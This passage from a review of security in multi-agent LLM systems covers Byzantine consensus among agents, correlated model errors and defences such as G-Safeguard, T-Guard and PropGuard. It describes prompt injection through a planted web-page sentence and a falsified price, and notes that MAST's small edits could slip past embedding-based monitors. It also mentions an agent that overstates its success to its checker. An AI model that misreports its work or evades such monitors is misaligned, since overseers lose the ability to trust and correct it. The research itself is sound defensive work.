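| Condition, no liars present | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
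| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that liars may be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions don't mention liars | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Even when no agent was lying, warning the agents about liars lowered their success rate by 16 percentage points and doubled the time they took to agree.

Berdoz et al. then added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one made agreement much rarer. The Byzantine agents had less freedom than Lamport and colleagues allow, since they had to send everyone the same message. When groups failed, they almost always ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong result. This was partly due to the stopping rule, since with four Byzantine agents among 12, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. Preventing agreement may be enough for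 an attacker, because a team that waits for agreement before acting would be stuck.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found that language-model agents can fail to agree even when liars make up less than a third of the group. These results come mostly from small models, and the large gap between the two Qwen models suggests that stronger ones would do better. But there is little reason to leave this step to a language model, since ordinary software could apply W-MSR or a median to the values the agents propose.

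### Letting each agent judge what it receives

Software can't average written answers to a maths problem, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts trimming to text in a method called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. It then scores its neighbours' answers the same way, discards up to $F$ of those that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

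The receiver does all the scoring, so a liar gains nothing by claiming to be certain. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, instead relies on the confidence each sender reports. The graph only needs to be $(F+1)$-robust, because agents discard answers from the bottom of the ranking and not from both ends. This robustness ensures that information can still spread through the team after every agent has discarded $F$ answers, but it doesn't ensure that the agents reach agreement or are right.

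Each test used seven agents. In most tests, four ran on a stronger model, two honest ones ran on a weaker model, and one attacker gave a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. The table shows the stronger agents' accuracy before and after discussion when all the agents could reach one another. Its last row is for a test with four honest agents and three attackers.

| Questions | Stronger agents' model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
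|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (100 questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| School competition maths (500 questions) | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Common sense (five full test sets) | Qwen3-4B | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
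| HMMT 2025 (harder competition maths) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Self-Anchored Consensus clearly limited the damage. Lee and colleagues also claim that it consistently improves performance, but the table doesn't support this. In four of the six tests, the stronger agents would have done slightly better by ignoring everyone else. GPT-5.6 Sol had answered every question correctly before the discussion began. The weaker agents usually gained more. On the 500 maths questions, for example, their score rose from 42% to 55%.

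The comparison with CP-WBFT also gives Self-Anchored Consensus an advantage, because the attack relies on false confidence, which CP-WBFT can't handle and the new method ignores by design. Lee et al. tested only one kind of attacker. A harder test would use an attacker that writes convincing wrong solutions, like the insider that Ju and colleagues trained. Lee et al. also acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong.

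The last test had three attackers among seven agents, which is more than the generals result allows. This doesn't contradict that result, because the method doesn't guarantee agreement and each agent can check a maths answer for itself, which it couldn't do with a report about a distant sensor.

### When every agent makes the same mistake

All these rules work only if the number of false reports stays within a limit, but a single manipulated input can make every honest agent's report false. Suppose five agents look up the price of a room on the same web page, where an attacker has changed £40 to £90, and all five report £90. W-MSR has no extreme value to discard, the median is £90, and every sample of messages leads to the same decision. In terms of the generals problem, $f$ is five out of five, even though none of the agents lied.

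Lamport and colleagues recognised in 1982 that a solution to the Byzantine Generals Problem makes all the working computers use the same input, but that input can still be meaningless if the sensor is faulty. They advised using several separate sensors for any important input, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

A shared model can have the same effect as a shared source. Suppose a misleading document fools a given agent 30% of the time. If the agents fail independently, the document fools a majority of three agents about 22% of the time and a majority of five about 16% of the time. If they are copies of one model that always fail together, it fools a majority 30% of the time, however many agents there are.

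Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Some of these pairs were closely related, but a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

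*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. If the 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, the vote would be right more than 99% of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions, but a vote could still be reasonable because a user may not know in advance which model is best. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't select a correct answer that only a few models give.

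Nobody was attacking those models. An attacker can look for inputs that mislead many models at once, so the models' mistakes could overlap more under attack than they ordinarily do.

The $n$ in $3f+1$ should therefore count participants that an attacker would have to mislead separately. Ten copies of one model reading the same web page count as one participant. Four agents with different models and different sources might count as four, but the results from Google's and Writer's models show that a designer can't assume this just because the models have different names. The designer would have to test how often the four are wrong together, on manipulated inputs as well as clean ones.

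## Checking sources and limiting damage

Voting can't correct a mistake that every agent shares, so a team also needs ways to check where its information came from and to limit the harm when it acts on something false.

### Where a claim came from

Suppose the planner in the room-booking case signs its order to book the hall. The signature proves that the planner sent the order, but it doesn't show that the requirement came from a sentence a stranger added to a web page.

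To catch this, the team needs provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and which agents have changed it. If the order included a note that the requirement came from the community centre's page, the executor could refuse it under a rule that only the user may set requirements.

Such records are hard to keep when agents rewrite what they read. A summary of ten web pages has ten origins, and a cautious system would trust it only as much as the least trusted page. After a few rounds of summarising, almost every message would be labelled untrusted, and the labels would no longer help anyone decide what to trust.

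A record of a message's source can also be accurate while the message is false. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that overstates its success to the agent checking its work. No outsider has compromised the first agent, and it sends the message in its proper role, so checking the sender reveals nothing wrong.

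Verified identities may be most useful after something has gone wrong. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, which gives agents verifiable identities and keeps tamper-resistant logs so operators can hold an agent accountable and revoke its access.

### Keeping instructions out of the data

Developers increasingly use a system's structure to separate instructions from data instead of asking the model to keep them apart, according to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. In the room-booking case, before any agent opens a web page, one agent could use the user's request alone to write the plan: list the rooms, drop those with fewer than 12 seats, and book the cheapest. A second agent would read the page but could return only a name, a capacity and a price for each room. The planted sentence fits none of these fields, so it would never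 reach the executor, however the attacker worded it.

A false number still gets through, however, because the agents can act on it without departing from the plan. If the attacker changes the small room's capacity to 8, for example, the team books the hall. True facts that an attacker has selected to mislead would get through for the same reason.

The fixed format also blocks useful information, such as a genuine notice that the small room is closed for repairs. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warn of a similar problem when a filter rewrites messages to make them safe. If the filter drops a subtle detail from a database query, the agent may get the wrong data, or data it shouldn't have.

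### Limiting permissions

If the executor can spend at most £60, it can't book the £90 hall, whether a planted instruction or a false capacity figure led it to try. Permission limits work even if no agent recognises the attack, but they only cap the loss. The executor could still book an unsuitable room for £55, and blocking the £90 booking leaves the user without a room.

Permissions also tend to spread. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of a checking agent that starts carrying out tasks because it inherited permissions nobody meant it to have. An attacker would then need to deceive only the checker.

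*AgentSafe* (2025) is a defence that controls what agents may send one another and store in memory. Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested it in *PropGuard* (2026) on teams of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Averaged over four communication graphs, AgentSafe cut the share of agents compromised by malicious tool output from 45% to 15%. It barely helped against false entries in memory, where the share fell from 36% to 35%. When the attacker planted wrong answers to common-sense questions, which break no permission rule, the share was 51% with or without it.

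### A monitor that cuts links

Other defences watch how messages affect the team over time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a monitor that runs after every round of discussion. It turns each agent's messages into an embedding and does the same for the messages sent along each link. A graph neural network then adjusts each agent's embedding in light of the agents that send it messages. From the result, $h_i$, the monitor calculates the probability that agent $i$ is under attack:

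$$p_i = \sigma(f_\theta(h_i)).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a learned scoring function and $\sigma$ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. In the next round, G-Safeguard removes all outgoing links from high-risk agents, so they still receive messages but can't influence other agents.

Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on labelled conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, then used it on teams of agents that ran on other models. The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong answers or behaved maliciously in randomly connected teams. The last two columns cover attacks through tools.

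| Model | Questions, before discussion | After three rounds | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard | Tool attack, three rounds | Tool attack, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% | 29% | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 44% | 22% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 54% | 37% | 65% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27% | 41% | 27% | 18% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 76% | 32% | 50% | 27% |

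On the questions, G-Safeguard mostly returned the error rate to its level before the discussion, as one would expect if it stopped mistakes from spreading but did not correct the first ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the monitor detects an attacker.

Tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four types of graph. The monitor may have cut off honest agents whose messages would have helped, but the results don't show whether it did. In teams with assigned roles, the monitor identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy, but this figure doesn't show how many honest agents it mistook for attackers.

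After training on teams of eight, the monitor also worked on larger teams, cutting the share of compromised agents from 51% to 12% in a team of 65 and from 23% to 2% in a team of 80.

### A monitor that withdraws trust

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes T-Guard, a prototype that starts with the agents that read outside material. It checks whether what such an agent writes matches what is visible in its environment. A mismatch may mean that something on the page has deceived the agent. But if a page displays a false price and the agent reports it faithfully, there is no mismatch to detect.

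T-Guard then updates a map of how far each agent can be trusted. The map builds on a model in which agent $i$ has a contamination value $T_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$T_i(t) = T_i(t-1) + \left[1 - T_i(t-1)\right]\left(\bar T_i(t-1)\right)^p.$$

Here $\bar T_i$ is the average value of the agents that send messages to agent $i$, and $p$ is greater than 1, which reduces the effect of weak contamination. Suppose $p$ is 1.4 and a clean agent receives messages from one fully contaminated agent and one clean one. Its value rises to 0.38 after one round and, if the senders don't change, to 0.61 after two. If it received messages only from the contaminated agent, its value would reach 1 after one round. When T-Guard stops classifying an agent as trusted, it revokes the agent's permission to take risky actions, such as changing critical files or starting conversations with other agents.

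Liang and colleagues tested T-Guard on GPT-4o teams and report that it blocked 94.8% of attacks. On average, only 48% of attacks succeeded without the defence, so this figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. T-Guard reduced the success rate to 5%, which means it stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It also cut the number of requests the system could handle by 8%, or 11% under heavy load.

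The first check detected about 94% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.5% to 3.7% of harmless inputs. Half the inputs in this test were attacks, far more than most teams would face. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, the check would raise about 36 false alarms for every attack. Operators would soon have more alarms than they could investigate, and they would lose the check's protection if they ignored them.

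### A monitor that repairs the source

Cutting a link also removes the useful part of an agent's message. If G-Safeguard cut off the reader in the room-booking case, the planner would lose the price list along with the planted instruction. PropGuard tries to keep the price list by finding where the problem began and repairing it there:

1. It records each agent's answers, incoming messages, memory and tool results in every round. A small neural network scores the answers for risk.
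2. An inspector, running on Qwen3.5-4B, starts from the riskiest answers and follows the links between agents and rounds. At each step it adds a connected record to the suspicious set or stops.
3. GPT-4o-mini examines each record in the set and decides whether it is harmful. A harmful record that no other harmful record feeds into counts as a source.
4. PropGuard repairs the source, for example by deleting an instruction or cleaning a memory entry. The agents that depended on it then redo their work in order.

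In the tests where AgentSafe couldn't reduce the effect of wrong answers, G-Safeguard cut the share of compromised agents from 51% to about 27%, and PropGuard cut it to 18%. For tool attacks, the share was 22% with G-Safeguard and 8% with PropGuard, and for false memories it was 15% and 6%. When Yan and colleagues replaced PropGuard's repair step with cutting links, the share of tasks it protected fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

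Redoing the work corrects messages and answers, but it can't recall an email or cancel a payment. In most of the tests, PropGuard ran after three rounds of discussion, so a real team would have to hold back any irreversible action until the check had finished. The main results don't show how often PropGuard makes unnecessary repairs when nobody has attacked the team.

### Attackers who know about the monitor

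Liang and colleagues' reported tests of T-Guard don't include an attacker who redesigns the attack around it, although they describe the threats it blocks as adaptive. The main tests of G-Safeguard and PropGuard don't include one either. This gap is serious because when Xue and colleagues let an attacker train against their message filter, the attack regained much of its effect.

MAST, the attack that makes small edits over several rounds, would be a hard test for G-Safeguard, which uses embeddings to monitor messages. MAST keeps each edited message's embedding very close to the original's, so G-Safeguard would receive almost the same input as in an honest conversation. Yan was the lead author of both MAST and PropGuard, but MAST isn't among the five attack settings in PropGuard's main tests.

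### Communication graphs that slow an attack

Designers could also try to choose a communication graph in which false information spreads slowly. In a star, every message passes through a central agent, which can mislead the whole team if it accepts false information. *NetSafe* (2024) found that star-shaped graphs were more susceptible to attack. In Liang and colleagues' tests without a defence, attacks also succeeded most often in a star (55% of runs), followed by a tree (52%), a ring (48%), a chain (46%) and a densely connected mesh (41%).

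Other results contradict this ranking. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often agents completed harmful tasks. On the OS-Harm benchmark, a single agent completed them in 4.5% of cases, a star in 9.1%, a mesh in 13.6% and a chain in 15.9%. On BrowserART, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, the mesh completed fewer than the single agent. Refusing a harmful task is a different skill from noticing a false message, which may explain part of the disagreement.

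But results can conflict even when the model and the type of question are the same. Two studies tested GPT-4o-mini teams on common-sense questions without a defence. Teams with random connections did worst in Wang and colleagues' tests (54% of agents compromised) and best in Yan and colleagues' (45%). According to a post about the architecture study, also titled *Architecture matters for multi-agent security*, the researchers had expected more consistent effects and can't fully explain what they found. They recommend testing each system as a whole.

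No graph is best, plausibly because adding links gives false information more routes but also gives each agent more sources to compare. This would explain why a chain held back the ideas in Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding team but not the wrong answers in He and colleagues' tests.

### The cost of suspicion

A more suspicious team may reject honest requests along with malicious ones. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of rejection in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. The researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The agents ran on five OpenAI models released in 2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

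The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added a safety instruction to every agent. The other was a "vaccine", a false memory in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also warned others or took other steps to stop the spread.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
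|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Each figure comes from 180 runs, so the active vaccine beat the active instruction by only four runs. The figures are also averages across models whose results differed. With GPT-4o-mini, the laboratory survived 86% of the time with the active vaccine, but half the time with either the passive vaccine or no defence.

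To measure the defences' side effects, Peigné and colleagues gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often they complied. The defences tended to reduce compliance, though the trade-off between security and compliance appeared only with some models. Testing the defences only against attacks would not have revealed it.

This is a narrow measure of cooperation, because it doesn't show whether the laboratory's research suffered. The researchers also added each defence to agents that had been working without it, and assumed that agents defended from the start would behave the same way. Berdoz and colleagues measured the harm to cooperation more directly, and found that their warning about liars made groups of honest agents less likely to agree.

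### When nobody checks the whole result

A team with good information and sound permissions can still fail because each agent leaves the overall result to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on Claude models, and nobody attacked them.

In one job, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

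With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, would not have predicted these results.

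Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, each member's tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. In the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

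That estimate may overstate how much the three behaviours explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the behaviours from transcripts, with access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every label, but the outcome could still have influenced which evidence it looked for. In the recommender job, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Most obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat partly helped two of the models in the sepsis job. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

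The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone and make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis job, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. The specification didn't lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making each agent's choices more cautious. In the recommender job, the combination brought teams to within a few points of a single agent on every model except Opus 4.6.

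A team that never tests its finished product would also miss the effects of a manipulated input, so a safety lead should help against attackers too, though nobody tested this. But a lead that can change any file is also an attractive target, and giving it that much access conflicts with limiting agents' permissions. One compromise would be to let the lead stop the work but not change it.

### Controls within and across organisations

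A project manager can appoint a safety lead only if one organisation runs the whole team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, divides systems by how much common governance the agents have. The report is a framework based on existing research and industry practice, without new experiments.

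Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in an internal system for processing claims. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. As agents share fewer rules, an organisation depends more on controls it can't apply alone.

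The defences in this section are harder to use when agents belong to different companies. PropGuard needs every agent's memory and messages, which a company could collect from its own agents but would struggle to get from a competitor's. In a marketplace, members could agree to sign messages, keep logs and report compromised agents, but a member might hide a compromise to protect its reputation. Reid and colleagues identify misaligned incentives as a source of new failures in such settings.

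On the open internet, an organisation can still restrict its own agent's permissions and check claims against its own sources. Reid and colleagues consider two settings for open environments, one of which is locking down an agent's scope. But an organisation can't remove a false article that its agents and everyone else's have read, so some of the remaining controls have to come from shared infrastructure and collective action.

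### Carrying on when a check fails

A team that suspects manipulation still has to decide what to do with stored information, pending actions and its own connections. Removing the attacker isn't enough, because agents can keep relying on what they have saved. Memory quarantine would keep new notes from outside sources in a separate store, and agents couldn't act on them until a second source or a person had confirmed them.

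For irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money, the team could require a quorum, a minimum number of approvals. If the team requires approval from two of its three approvers, an attacker who controls one can't authorise an action alone or block one that the other two approve. More generally, a team with $f$ compromised approvers needs $2f+1$ approvers in total and must require $f+1$ approvals. The honest approvers must check different evidence, or one false document could persuade them all.

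An agent could also switch to a safe solo mode, in which it stops relying on its teammates and acts only on its own information. Control engineers have worked out when this is safe for some physical systems. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets agents disconnect from the network, with each agent using only local calculations to decide when to connect. The paper proves that the system stays safe as long as the error in the agents' estimates stays below a threshold, and evaluates the method on four linked microgrids, which are small electricity networks.

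In *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026), an agent reconnects before it reaches its safety limit and disconnects again only after recovering to a stricter level. For example, a robot with an error limit of 1 m might reconnect when its error reaches 0.8 m and disconnect again only when the error falls below 0.3 m. The gap between the two thresholds keeps it from switching constantly.

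These guarantees assume that reconnecting helps. An agent that left because its teammates' messages were false would gain nothing by returning to the same messages, so it needs a safe action it can take alone, such as stopping at the roadside. Even that can cause harm if hundreds of vehicles do it together, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt recommend stress tests that deliberately delay or corrupt messages to see whether a team can keep working when some of its agents fail.

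### Design principles compared

"Argument only" means that the case for a principle rests on reasoning and not on a measured result in teams of agents.

| Principle | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensing | Agents all rely on one false reading | PoseGuard, which uses a vehicle's own sensors, caught 58–84% of small-shift driving attacks in simulation | Extra sensors; no help where only one agent can see |
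| Signatures and provenance | Forged messages; strangers' requests that look like orders | Proofs for signatures; argument only for tracing claims through summaries | True origin doesn't mean true content |
| Separating data from instructions | Planted instructions | Argument only | Loses information that fits no field; false facts get through |
| Narrow permissions | A deceived agent takes a harmful action | AgentSafe cut compromise through tools from 45% to 15% but didn't stop wrong answers | Blocks some legitimate actions |
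| Monitoring and repair | False content spreads between agents | PropGuard cut compromise by wrong answers from 51% to 18%; no test against attackers who adapt to it | Computing time, false alarms and access to every agent's data |
| Choosing the communication graph | Fast spread through central agents | Conflicting results | Fewer links leave fewer sources to compare |
| Trimming extreme reports | A minority of agents lie | Proofs, if the number of liars stays within a limit | Fails when most agents share an error |
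| Fixed rules for shared resources | Deadlock | No deadlocks in 20 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Designers must foresee the conflict |
| Quorum for irreversible actions | One deceived agent does permanent harm | Argument only | Delay, and deadlock if approvers wait for one another |
| Memory quarantine | A false note takes effect later | Argument only | Useful notes become available late |
| Safety lead and written specification | Nobody checks the whole result | Most reliable remedy in teams of Claude agents; no attacker | The lead becomes a valuable target |
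| Safe solo mode | Teammates' messages are missing or unreliable | Proofs for some control systems; argument only against false messages | In ROBOSAC's tests, precision was 63.5 alone and 81.3 with five honest teammates |
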